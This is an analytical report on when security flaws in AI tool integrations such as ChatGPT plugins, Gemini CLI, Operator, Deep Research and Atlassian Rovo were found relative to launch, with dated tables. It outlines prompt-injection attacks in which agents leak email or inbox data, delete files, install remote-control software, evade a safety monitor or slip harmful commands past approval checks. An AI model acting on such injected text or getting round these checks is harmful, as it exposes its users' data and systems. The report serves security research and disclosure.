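# When security flaws in AI tool integrations are found: before launch, during beta, or after release

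## AI tool integrations, their flaws, and how to date a flaw against a launch

A tool integration is any link that lets an AI model read from or act on outside software. The first widely used chatbots could do little more than answer from their training data. Since 2023, companies have connected their chatbots to email, calendars, cloud storage, code repositories and web browsers. The connections have gone by several names, including plugins, connectors, MCP servers and agents. Security researchers keep finding exploitable flaws in these integrations, meaning weaknesses that someone has shown can be used to read, change or run something without permission.

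Vendors commonly say that they tested their products before release. Judging how much that testing caught requires knowing when each flaw was found relative to the launch. Both dates can be ambiguous, because a product can open to the public in several stages and a flaw has at least four dates, of which press coverage tends to give only the last. For one widely reported set of flaws in ChatGPT plugins, the lag is either under 100 days or nearly a year, depending on which date is used.

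### From a request to an action

Someone who keeps work files in Google Drive might type into ChatGPT, "Find my project brief in Google Drive and summarize the next steps" (an example from OpenAI's current help page, *Connected apps in ChatGPT*). The model can't do this by itself because a language model only outputs text, and some other process has to act on that text. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the launch post for the company's first tool integrations, begins its explanation with this limit.

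The user first connects a Google account to ChatGPT. Google lists the permissions ChatGPT is requesting, the user agrees, and Google issues a token, a credential that lets a program into the account without the user's password. Many integrations use a standard called OAuth for this exchange. When the user asks for a summary of a file in Google Drive, ChatGPT's software sends the model that request with a list of the available tools and instructions for calling each one. The model responds with a call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and the search terms. An ordinary program reads the call, attaches the token and sends the search to Google Drive, which checks the token and returns the file. The file's contents then go to the model in the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model writes the summary.

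It could also write another call. If the brief mentions a meeting and the user has connected a calendar, the next output may be an instruction to create an event. Users can have ChatGPT ask before every step, let it read freely, or, for some apps, let it take all supported actions without asking. According to OpenAI, this setting affects when ChatGPT asks but doesn't change the access the user granted at the start.

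Tool integrations differ mainly in who builds the link and in how many steps the model takes alone. The Drive example uses a *connector*, an integration that gives an AI product access to a user's account in another service (OpenAI now calls this an "app"). In 2023, a *plugin* was a link that an outside company built for ChatGPT by describing its own service in a file for the model to read. Expedia, Slack, Zapier and nine other companies built the first ones. In OpenAI's current help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a bundle that can hold written instructions, connected apps and interactive extensions, and some bundles link to no outside service. A report of a flaw in "ChatGPT plugins" therefore needs a year before anyone can date the flaw against a launch.

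The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic published in late 2024 so that developers would no longer have to write a separate link for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a developer wraps a service in an *MCP server*, which any AI application with a matching client can connect to. The server gives the model a list of tools it may call, along with documents and ready-made prompts (Simon Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, November 2024). In the first working version, Anthropic's desktop app ran these servers as programs on the user's computer. Anthropic supplied a ready-made server for Google Drive, which could have replaced the connector in the example above without any change to the request.

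An *agent product* carries out multi-step tasks with tools. According to its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI began rolling out "dots" on 29 September 2026. These are always-on agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations. A user might ask a dot to keep a project on schedule and never see most of the tool calls it makes. Some ChatGPT tasks also no longer need the user to start them, because a new Gmail message can trigger them. A stranger who knows the user's address can therefore decide when the model starts reading and write part of what it reads.

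### Two families of flaw

The older kind of flaw is the ordinary software error, in which a program fails to check something between the request and the action. It might not check that the person asking for a token is the person it belongs to, or that an input has the expected form. These errors can occur without a language model and are familiar in web security. The security guidance for the Model Context Protocol describes a typical case, in which a server accepts tokens without verifying that they were issued for that server, so a legitimate credential for one service gives access to another. In TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*, the analyst Daniel Kennedy called one of the plugin errors "sort of a well-trod problem" and expected old tricks to work on the new platform for a while.

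With errors of this sort, the check is either there or missing, so a competent tester who looks in the right place will find the gap, and a developer can close it by adding the check.

Prompt injection is a different kind of flaw, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's wishes. In the Drive example, the model receives the text of the brief in the same stream as the request to summarise it. If a colleague, or an outsider with editing rights, has written instructions into the brief, the format doesn't indicate whose instructions the model should follow. The model has only the wording and its training to go on, and it sometimes follows the wrong person. This can happen even when every program in the chain works correctly, with a valid token, the right file from Drive and a correctly formed call.

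Within two months of the first ChatGPT plugins, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that used two plugins to steal a user's email. He had ChatGPT visit a web page through one plugin, and instructions on the page led it to fetch the email through the other and leak it. Willison (2023) reported the attack on 19 May 2023 in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, and knew of no earlier working demonstration against ChatGPT plugins that leaked private data.

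No single code change would end prompt injection. A vendor can train the model to resist it, filter what the model reads, or require approval for risky steps. These defenses may greatly lower the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks in a test that achieve their goal. But "fixed" means something weaker here than for a missing login check, because a vendor may block the specific attack a researcher reported and leave the same route open to different wording.

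A tool integration brings the two families together because it joins a model that can be misled to programs that hold real credentials. A chatbot that falls for injected text gives a bad answer if it has no tools, but the same failure leaks mail if it holds a token for someone's mailbox. The damage then depends on ordinary engineering: how much the token gives access to, where outgoing requests may go, and whether the approval step has a gap. In 2023, OpenAI accordingly limited the two plugins it hosted itself. Its browsing plugin could fetch pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" some of the risk, and its code interpreter ran without internet access. Those limits didn't cover WebPilot and Zapier, the plugins from outside developers that Rehberger used in his demonstration. The demonstration worked by using each plugin's normal function, so both could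 easily have passed if tested separately.

### How a flaw becomes public

Most of what outsiders know about these flaws comes from *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. This protects users, but it leaves the public record months behind what researchers and vendors already know. In March 2024, Salt Security (2024), a company that sells protection for software interfaces, published its findings on ChatGPT plugins. Its head researcher, Yaniv Balmas, told TechTarget at the time that the team had already found flaws in custom GPTs, the feature then replacing plugins, and would withhold the details so that OpenAI could fix them. A count of published GPT flaws made that week would have missed those. Sometimes the delay ends before the flaw is fixed. The security company Tenable asked OpenAI for a security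 contact on 23 December 2024 about a way to plant and extract ChatGPT's stored memories, and published *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* while a solution was still outstanding. That advisory includes a dated disclosure timeline, which is about the best evidence available for dating a flaw.

A *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a specific software vulnerability, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It lets the finder, vendor and customer confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The year marks when somebody reserved the number or made the flaw public, so the discovery may have come the year before. CVEs suit software that customers install and patch themselves. When a vendor repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and many flaws in hosted AI products have no CVE.

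*Bug bounties* pay outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within a programme's rules. Vendors often have a specialist firm such as Bugcrowd receive the reports, and OpenAI's automatic reply sent Tenable there. Each submission is timestamped, so a bounty record gives a firm reporting date if the parties choose to release it. If a programme pays for missing login checks but excludes some kinds of prompt injection, researchers have less reason to look for the excluded kinds, so the product may contain them even if the record doesn't. Outsiders can only attack what they can reach, so a bounty open to everyone will find nearly all of its flaws after release, unless the vendor gives some researchers early access.

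### Launch dates and flaw dates

This report uses three terms to describe a launch. *First public access* is the first day anyone outside the vendor and its invited testers could use the product. A *limited release* is a stage open only to some customers, such as a waitlist, one subscription tier or a capped pilot. *Wide release* is the day the product opened to all ordinary customers, whatever the vendor called that release.

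ChatGPT plugins first became available to the public on 23 March 2023, when OpenAI began letting in users and developers from a waitlist. This counts as public access because customers from a waitlist use their own accounts and mail, so a flaw can hurt them from the first day, whereas invited testers examine a product for the vendor before it goes out. Staged openings have become common (Perplexity's AI browser Comet also had one), so each stage needs its own date.

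A vendor's labels are a poor guide to a product's release stage. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's browsing feature left beta on 17 October 2023. Plus and Enterprise subscribers no longer had to turn it on in their settings, but the audience stayed much the same. A "research preview" that every customer can open counts as a wide release. Some products go to everyone at once, so first public access and wide release fall on the same day. Others close down without ever having a wide release.

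A flaw has its own sequence of dates:

- *Found*: the earliest day on which, by some record, a person knew of the flaw. An attacker may have known sooner and kept quiet.
- *Reported*: the day the vendor learned of it. When the vendor's own staff find the flaw, this is the same day.
- *Fixed*: the day a repair reached users. For prompt injection this often means only that a particular demonstration stopped working.
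- *Published*: the day the public could read about it.

The *discovery lag* is then a subtraction:

discovery lag = date found − date of first public access

The lag is measured in days and is negative when someone found the flaw before the launch. A flaw found ten days before first public access has a lag of −10. If the record gives only a month, the lag is a range, calculated from the first and last days of that month. If the record gives only a reporting or publication date, the calculation yields an upper limit on the lag, because nobody can report a flaw before finding it.

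The lag runs from launch to discovery, so it doesn't measure how long the flaw existed. If a vendor introduces an error in an update a year after launch and a researcher finds it the next day, the lag is 366 days. The lag also doesn't measure how long users were at risk, which depends on the date of the fix. A single task may pass through a chat product, a connector and a third party's service, so it makes sense to count from the launch of the component that needs the repair. When the flaw lies in a combination of components, as in Rehberger's demonstration, the count must start on the day the public could first use them together.

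### Four timing classes

With these dates in hand, a flaw falls into one of four classes.

| Timing class | Discovery lag | What else the record must show |
|---|---|---|
| Found and fixed before first public access | Negative | A fix dated before first public access |
| Reported before first public access but unfixed at launch | Negative | A report dated before first public access, and a later fix or none |
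| Found during limited release | Zero or positive | A discovery date before wide release, or no wide release at all |
| Found after wide release | Zero or positive | A discovery date on or after wide release |

Vendors hope their testing will find flaws in time to fix them before first public access. Flaws caught this way leave the least public evidence, because no customer was exposed and nobody has to publish anything. If a vendor had a report of a flaw before launch and shipped with it anyway, the testing worked and the decision to ship needs explaining. A flaw found during limited release is a mixed result, because the limit reduced the number of customers exposed but some still were. If a flaw is found after wide release, the earlier checks either missed it or took place before the change that caused it.

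Findings are harder to sort when the record describes a kind of flaw rather than a particular one. Before the March 2023 launch, OpenAI's red teamers (people who attack a system with the vendor's consent to find its weaknesses) had found that plugins released without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent email. Fifty-seven days after the launch, Willison described Rehberger's attack. OpenAI did not publish what its red teamers had done, so an outsider cannot tell whether Rehberger's attack used a known flaw that OpenAI had left unfixed or a new one. It seems fairest to treat two findings as the same flaw only if both the route of attack and the consequence match. By that rule, Rehberger's counts as a new finding during limited release, with a lag of at most 57 days. The rule favors vendors, because it does not fault a company that knew about a class of attack when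 someone finds a new instance of it.

### The Salt Labs plugin findings

Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, found three types of flaw in ChatGPT plugins, all of them ordinary errors in the use of OAuth. The first was in ChatGPT itself, which did not properly check that a user had asked to install a plugin. A victim who followed a link could unknowingly install an attacker's plugin that passed on what the victim typed. The second was in PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, which did not verify who was requesting access. Through the AskTheCode plugin, an attacker could have read a victim's private GitHub repositories without the victim doing anything. The third was in several plugins, including Charts by Kesem AI, that did not check where they were sending a user's credentials. A victim who clicked a link could have lost control of their account with the plugin.

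Salt Security announced the flaws on 13 March 2024 but did not say when it found them. According to TechTarget, the flaw in ChatGPT itself was discovered in June 2023. SC Media says Salt Labs reported to OpenAI in July 2023 and to the plugin developers in September, which is consistent with a June discovery. Salt Security wrote that the vendors fixed everything quickly, while SecurityWeek said only that patches came in the months after the reports. Neither gives a fix date, so nobody can work out how long users were exposed.

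The launch dates are more certain because OpenAI recorded them as they happened. The end of the product is also clear. According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on the company's forum, users could not start new plugin conversations from 19 March 2024.

| Event | Date | Days after first public access |
|---|---|---|
| First public access (waitlist) | 23 March 2023 | 0 |
| Beta for all Plus subscribers begins | 12 May 2023 | 50 |
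| Salt Labs finds the flaw in ChatGPT | June 2023 | 70 to 99 |
| Salt Labs reports to OpenAI | July 2023 | 100 to 130 |
| Salt Labs reports to plugin developers | September 2023 | 162 to 191 |
| Vendors fix the flaws | Later in 2023 or early 2024, no exact date | Unknown |
| Salt Security publishes | 13 March 2024 | 356 |
| New plugin conversations end | 19 March 2024 | 362 |

The discovery lag for the flaw in ChatGPT is therefore 70 to 99 days. Counting to the publication date instead would give 356 days, which is at least 257 days too long. Salt Labs found the flaw in the first third of the product's life, within seven weeks of the beta for Plus subscribers. Because publication came six days before OpenAI closed plugins to new conversations, using that date would make it seem that the flaw had gone unnoticed for almost the product's whole life.

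The lag is less certain for the flaws in PluginLab and the individual plugins. SecurityWeek dates their discovery to the summer of 2023, and they were reported in September, so the lag is at most 191 days from the platform's opening on 23 March. The true figure is probably smaller. AskTheCode and Charts by Kesem AI were separate products with their own launch dates, and no ChatGPT user could have had them before the platform opened.

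All three types of flaw count as found during limited release. The May 2023 beta reached all Plus subscribers over the following week, but VKTR noted at the time that free users had no access, and OpenAI's release notes record no later opening to them. A release to one subscription tier is limited, so ChatGPT plugins never had a wide release. One could also defensibly treat paying subscribers as the ordinary customer base for a feature like this, which would put wide release at about 19 May and the findings after it. A tally of flaws found after wide release can therefore depend heavily on how wide release is defined, and anyone who publishes one should state the definition they used.

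In this case the date of publication distorts the lag and leaves the class alone. It would not take much for it to distort both. Salt Security's announcement described plugins as "now known as GPTs", and OpenAI had introduced GPTs on 6 November 2023. Anyone who took that phrase literally and measured against the GPT launch would find publication 128 days after it and discovery at least 129 days before it. The same flaw would then look like a late catch or an early one, depending on which date went into the subtraction. (Neither result is right, as the June finding concerned plugins. Salt Labs found its GPT flaws separately.)

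Incident databases can misdate flaws. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists this case as *Critical Security Flaws in ChatGPT Plugins Exposed User Data and Accounts* (2024) and dates it 13 March 2024, so a quarterly count based on the monitor would place the flaws three quarters after Salt Labs found the first of them. The entry's machine-written notes are even less reliable. According to one, criminals had already exploited the flaws to steal data, although Salt Security had seen no evidence of this.

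## Flaws found after release: the public record, product by product

Salt Labs found its flaw in ChatGPT plugins 70 to 99 days after first public access. Researchers found flaws in many later products in less than a week. Google connected its chatbot Bard to users' email and documents on 19 September 2023, and a researcher reported a working attack to Google the same day.

The two tables in this section cover 18 flaws from 2023 to 2026. The first lists flaws in products with a known launch date. Launch dates should come from the vendor's own pages and flaw dates from the finder's, with the following exceptions. Some researchers don't date their posts, so the table uses the day Simon Willison wrote about them on his weblog, which makes the lag an upper limit. His notes from the time also supply the launch dates of Operator and Notion's agents, and a few entries for later flaws come from public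 notices. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, is included based on press reports, without a count of days.

| Product | First public access | First dated sign of the flaw | Lag in days | Published | Fixed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Within a week* | | | | | | |
| Google Bard Extensions | 19 Sept 2023 | Report, 19 Sept 2023 | 0 | By 4 Nov 2023 | By 19 Oct 2023 | Chat history leaks |
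| Notion 3.0 agents | 18 Sept 2025 | Publication, 19 Sept 2025 | 1 at most | 19 Sept 2025 | Later, no exact date | Client data leaks |
| Claude computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | Publication, 24 Oct 2024 | 2 at most | 24 Oct 2024 | No date | Agent deletes all files |
| Gemini CLI | 25 June 2025 | Report, 27 June 2025 | 2 at most | 28 July 2025 | 25 July 2025 | Attacker's commands run |
| OpenAI Operator | 23 Jan 2025 | Report, about 27 Jan 2025 | About 4 | By 17 Feb 2025 | About 10 Feb 2025 (demonstration only) | Personal details leak |
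| ChatGPT Atlas | Oct 2025 | Press reports, days later | A few | Oct 2025 | No date | Agent obeys hidden instructions |
| *Within three months* | | | | | | |
| ChatGPT Deep Research with Gmail | 4 June 2025 | Report, 18 June 2025 | 14 at most | 18 Sept 2025 | Early Aug 2025 | Inbox data leaks |
| ChatGPT plugins (Rehberger) | 23 Mar 2023 | Publication, by 19 May 2023 | 57 at most | By 19 May 2023 | No date | Email leaks |
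| *Possibly later* | | | | | | |
| Outside developers' ChatGPT plugins (Salt Labs) | 23 Mar 2023 | Report, Sept 2023 | 191 at most | 13 Mar 2024 | No exact date | Account takeover |
| ChatGPT connectors and memory (ZombieAgent) | 4 June 2025 (connectors) | Fix, Dec 2025 | 210 at most | By 8 Jan 2026 | Dec 2025 | Data leaks, account takeover |
| Gemini CLI, a later flaw | 25 June 2025 | CVE number from 2026 | Unknown | 2026 | Version 0.39.1 | Takeover of automated build systems |

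Six products had a documented flaw within a week of release, and two more had one within three months. The last three rows list further flaws in products already counted. The dates don't prove that any flaw in the table took longer than three months to find.

That is weaker evidence for early discovery than it looks, because the inclusion rule favors flaws found quickly. A researcher writing in launch week mentions the launch because it is news, while someone attacking a year-old product has little reason to say when it opened. The next table lists flaws with at least one firm date but no confirmed date of first public access.

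| Product and route | Reported | Fixed | Published | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, through a link | 15 Apr 2025 | 11 July 2025, after a failed first fix | July 2025 | Attacker's instructions run in the user's session |
| Copilot for Word, through a document | About Mar 2026 | No complete fix by publication | By 29 July 2026 | Altered documents that spread the attack |
| Atlassian Rovo, through a document | 23 May 2026 | Unconfirmed | 5 Aug 2026 | Company data leaks |
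| ChatGPT workspace agents, through a link (AgentForger) | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 2026 | Attacker controls an agent inside the company |
| Atlassian Rovo, through a link (RovoBlast) | No date | 8 July 2026 | 7 Aug 2026 | Company data leaks |
| Claude's web fetch tool, through a web page | No date | By 15 July 2026 | By 15 July 2026 | User's name, city and employer leak |
| Claude Code auto mode, through downloaded files | No date | No date | By 27 Aug 2026 | Attacker's code runs |

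Neither table includes EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, because its dates are unconfirmed. Later sections cover Comet, ChatGPT agent, Claude for Chrome, and two products with flaws that researchers had reported before launch, Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Cowork.

The flaws in this table are not a random sample, because researchers choose well-known products and publish when an attack works. Products that were attacked without success are missing, and so are flaws that vendors fixed early. For example, on his blog, Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger describes a flaw in Google Colab, a tool for writing and running code in the browser, that could have leaked data through images. The flaw wasn't serious when he reported it, but he expected an upcoming feature to make it so. Google fixed it before the feature arrived.

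Each short lag in the table shows that the vendor's checks before launch left a flaw that an outsider could exploit within days or weeks. The table can't show what share of products have such flaws, or what share of a product's flaws are found early. Because it lists the first documented flaw for each product, its lags are also shorter than they would be for a typical flaw.

### Gemini CLI: two days

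Gemini CLI is a coding agent that runs in the command line, where it can read a project's files and run commands. Google released it on 25 June 2025. On 27 June the security company Tracebit reported that a project from an untrusted source could make Gemini CLI run an attacker's commands without the user noticing.

The attack needed both types of flaw. A prompt injection in an ordinary-looking project file misled the model. Gemini CLI asks the user before it runs a command, which should have contained the damage, but a user could approve one kind of command for the rest of the session. The program checked later commands against that approval too loosely, so a harmful command could pass as an approved one. The display could also hide the harmful part of the command. In Tracebit's demonstration, a user asked Gemini about a project, and the attack stole the credentials stored in their command-line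 session.

Google first rated the report low in severity. It gave the report a much higher rating on 23 July, 26 days later, and released a fixed version two days after that. Tracebit published on 28 July, the date it had agreed with Google. The product had been open for 33 days by then, so using the publication date would have moved this case out of the first group.

Google might have caught at least part of this before launch, because the loose check seems to have been easy to find. Several other people discovered it independently in the month before the fix. Tracebit also looked at OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, which did not appear vulnerable, and reported that both examined commands more carefully. Google replied that the product's security depends on sandboxing (running the agent in a sealed-off environment) and that users without a sandbox see a permanent red warning. But the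 sandbox was off by default. A tester who assumed it was on might have seen the loose check and thought it harmless.

### Why the first week yields so much

Researchers reuse old attacks on new products. Google announced Bard Extensions on 19 September 2023 (Pinsky, 2023, *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*). Rehberger tested the feature by asking Bard to summarize YouTube videos he had prepared for older experiments, and it followed the instructions in them. He then worked with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake on getting data out, as he explains in *Hacking Google Bard* on Embrace The Red. They found a way around Google's restrictions on loading images, and an attacker could then use a shared document to obtain the user's conversation. Singh, writing for the bug bounty company HackerOne, reports that the whole effort took under 24 hours.

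The fix can't be dated as precisely as the discovery. Rehberger asked about it a month later because he wanted to show the attack at a conference, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed the problem. The fix could have reached users on any of the 30 days in between. Willison (2023) linked to the published account on 4 November.

Anthropic's computer use feature lets Claude operate a desktop computer using screenshots, the mouse and the keyboard. It was released as a public beta on 22 October 2024 (Anthropic, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Two days later, Martin's *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (2024) showed that a PDF could cause Claude to delete every file on the system. Claude recognized the danger in Martin's first version and stopped, but it carried out a disguised version. Rehberger's *ZombAIs*, published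 on Embrace The Red, reported that a web page had caused Claude to install software that gave him remote control of the machine. Willison (2024) wrote about that result on 25 October.

Both researchers noted that Anthropic had warned users about this kind of risk. The company released the beta knowing that prompt injection could work, and it told users to take precautions. The two-day lag is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its testing.

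OpenAI described its defenses more confidently when it launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January 2025. In a passage Willison quoted at the time, OpenAI said the model had recognized all but one of the prompt injections in an early internal red-teaming session. A second model, the monitor, checked for suspicious content and could pause the agent. Only Pro subscribers could use Operator, so Rehberger paid $200 for a month's access. He sent OpenAI demonstrations that got past the monitor. Text on a web page led Operator to open a site where the user was logged in, copy private contact details and type them into a page the attacker controlled.

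Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* dates that report to "about three weeks" before publication, and Willison (2025) linked to the post on 17 February, which gives a lag of roughly four days. The demonstrations had stopped working about a week before the post. Rehberger thought it very likely that other attacks would still work, so the table records a fix for the demonstrations only. His own attacks had sometimes triggered the monitor, and he kept refining them until they worked. A vendor's internal session can end with one miss and still leave plenty for an outsider to find, because the outsider can keep trying.

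Notion, a workspace app for documents and databases, released its 3.0 agents on 18 September 2025. The next day, Willison (2025) described a report by Abi Raghuram of the security company CodeIntegrity, in which hidden text in a PDF made an agent use its own web search tool to send out a client list with each company's revenue. The flaw was public a day after launch, so Notion had almost no time to fix it before then. The Decoder later reported that Notion had updated its agents' security.

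Atlas followed a month later. In launch week, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said the company had done "extensive red-teaming" and trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, according to mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). ITPro reported that researchers spotted several serious flaws, including a prompt injection technique, within days of the release.

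OpenAI also kept looking for flaws after release. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, published in December 2025, describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that helps the company find and patch exploits in the browser. Flaws that a vendor finds this way enter a public table only if the vendor publishes them one by one with dates. Fortune (2025) quoted the company as saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved.'" If that is right, testing before launch will never catch every flaw, and the lag for an agent product depends heavily on how many capable people attack it in the first days.

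### Deep Research: two weeks or seven months

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages and files, then writes a report. OpenAI launched it in February 2025. In September the security company Radware announced that a single email could make the agent leak the contents of a user's Gmail inbox. Judging by those dates, the flaw appears to have gone unnoticed for seven months.

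Deep Research could not read Gmail when it launched. A copy of OpenAI's release note, devicebase's *Connectors in beta for deep research (Plus, Pro, Team, Enterprise, Edu)* (2025), dates the Gmail connector to 4 June 2025, and ForkLog quotes an OpenAI post from the same day. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June. The attack needed both the agent and the connector, so the time from release to report should be counted from 4 June, not from Deep Research's launch.

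| Count starts at | Days to report (18 June) | Days to publication (18 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Research launch, February 2025 | 110 to 137 | 202 to 229 |
| Gmail connector for Deep Research, 4 June 2025 | 14 | 106 |

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that starts with an email to the victim containing instructions that can be invisible to a human reader. When the victim asks Deep Research to go through the inbox for some ordinary purpose, the agent reads the attacker's email along with the rest, collects personal details from other messages and sends them to an outside server. The victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

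Radware needed several rounds to make the attack work reliably. The agent refused the first versions, then treated the outside address as suspicious. Later versions worked only some of the time, and the final one succeeded in every repeated test. If 4 June was the first day that Radware could connect Gmail to Deep Research, the team did all of this within two weeks. It sent OpenAI an improved version a day after the first report. The early refusals suggest that OpenAI had anticipated this kind of attack and that its defenses slowed a determined team by days.

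Earlier leaks such as EchoLeak sent data out from the user's side when the assistant displayed something the attacker controlled, such as an image. ShadowLeak ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so a company's own network defenses had nothing to inspect. Radware sells protection against such attacks and has a reason to stress this point, but the point does follow from where the agent runs.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* gives 3 September as the date of the fix, which would mean users were exposed for about a month longer. The Record reports both dates. Radware saw no sign that anyone had used the attack.

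Free users did not have the connectors in June 2025, and neither did Plus and Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Under the earlier classification, the flaw therefore counts as one found during limited release.

### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Rehberger published a report on flaws in AI products nearly every day, in a series called Month of AI Bugs. The series is a useful cross-section because one person applied similar methods to many products, including some that the press mostly ignores.

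Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. One covers deep research agents in general, and the last demonstrates an experimental AI virus. The other 27 cover 15 products, 12 of them coding tools. Windsurf has four posts, and Amp, Devin, Google Jules and Amazon Q Developer have three each. OpenHands has two. ChatGPT, ChatGPT Codex, Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Manus, AWS Kiro and Cline have one each.

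Only a few titles show whether the vendor had fixed the flaw by then. Three posts, all about Amp, announce a fix in the title. Three more flaws, in Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, have CVE numbers, which usually go with a patch that customers can install. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first 15 posts and found that vendors had fixed some of the flaws but had left "an alarming number" open after 90 or 120 days' notice. He thought that fixing most of the remaining flaws would have made the tools much less useful.

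Much of the work happened in spring. A flaw that Rehberger published in the first half of August after 90 or 120 days' notice must have reached its vendor between early April and mid-May.

Most of the attacks were not new. Against OpenHands, Rehberger reused an attack that had given him control of a computer through Claude ten months earlier. Other flaws were ordinary errors, such as the loose check on folder names in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, which is supposed to confine a model to certain folders. Another researcher, Elad Beber, had independently reported the same mistake. Developers of at least some of these products could have tested for attacks that had already been published. Without each product's launch date, though, readers can't tell from the series how long any of the flaws had been present before they were found.

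### Rovo, and whether the finds tail off

Atlassian's Rovo is a reasonable place to check whether a product runs out of easy flaws, as one would expect, when researchers report them and the vendor fixes them. The assistant searches and acts across Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds a company's documents, and it can connect to more than 50 other platforms. Atlassian switches it on by default for its paid plans. In August 2026, two security companies published separate ways to make it leak company data.

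Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that a link could carry an attacker's instructions into the chat of Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. A logged-in employee only had to click the link once, and Rovo showed no warning. Rovo would then search whatever that employee could see, and its built-in research agent, which can browse arbitrary websites by itself, sent the results to an outside site. Atlassian fixed the flaw on its own servers on 8 July 2026 and paid a $6,000 bounty, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the publication of the finding to 7 August, after a talk at the DEF CON conference.

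PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that uses instructions placed in a document. When a user uploads the file and asks for help with ordinary work, Rovo sends Jira and Confluence contents to the attacker. The attack worked even when an administrator had turned off web search, because Rovo opened the attacker's address with a different tool. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May, followed up twice and published on 5 August, 74 days after its report. The Hacker News could not establish whether the July fix affected this attack.

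The two attacks use different entry points, but both depend on Rovo's ability to reach outside addresses. Each new tool with that ability could give data another way out, and existing settings may not cover it. This suggests that more flaws will be found as vendors add features. These two cases don't prove it, because neither company says when Atlassian added the tools in question, so nobody can calculate how long after release the flaws were found.

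ChatGPT's history is better dated. In April 2025 Tenable reported that a link could place instructions in the chat box and submit them without the user's confirmation. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), a first fix reached everyone on 30 April, Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted, and OpenAI announced further protections on 11 July. The first fix came 15 days after Tenable's report, and the July announcement came 87 days after it.

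Nearly eleven months after that second fix, the same kind of attack worked in ChatGPT's newer builder for workspace agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* describes how a link to the builder could carry instructions that the builder executed. Zenity Labs, which found the flaw, called it AgentForger. An employee who clicked the link would unknowingly create an agent that took orders from the attacker by email and had access to the employee's connected accounts. The employee had to be logged in, have access to workspace agents and have already authorized at least one connector. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, far faster than in 2025. Varonis had found a similar link flaw in Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, before it found the one in Rovo.

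The companies were fixing individual flaws while the same design kept appearing elsewhere. After ShadowLeak, Radware reported ZombieAgent, an attack that used ChatGPT's memory and connectors, and OpenAI patched the flaw in December 2025. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports actual thefts, but that summary is machine-written and deserves the same doubt as the monitor's entry on plugins. Gemini CLI, patched in July 2025, had another critical flaw the following year. ADGM, the authority that runs Abu Dhabi's financial center, told organizations to treat that flaw as an emergency.

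Willison's *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* offers some evidence on the other side. It describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an AI assistant by emailing it, and none succeeded. He concluded that training models to resist prompt injection seems to make the attacks much harder, although failed attempts by volunteers don't rule out that a better attacker could succeed. If models keep improving in this way, easily found flaws could run out even as vendors add features.

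Claude Code's auto mode lets a classifier, instead of the user, decide which of the coding agent's actions may go ahead. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested it for Anthropic against 72 attack scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most plans on 14 August 2026. By 27 August, Rehberger had published an attack that he said worked 80% of the time, in which the agent ran harmful code from files it had downloaded. One reader objected that this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions, and Willison agreed. The test may have been sound for the attacks it covered, but it apparently didn't cover the one Rehberger used.

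In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that a web page could get Claude's web fetch tool to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying its staff had already identified the problem, and has since fixed it. For this flaw, the discovery date is earlier than any date in the table, and an outsider could still exploit it after the company knew.

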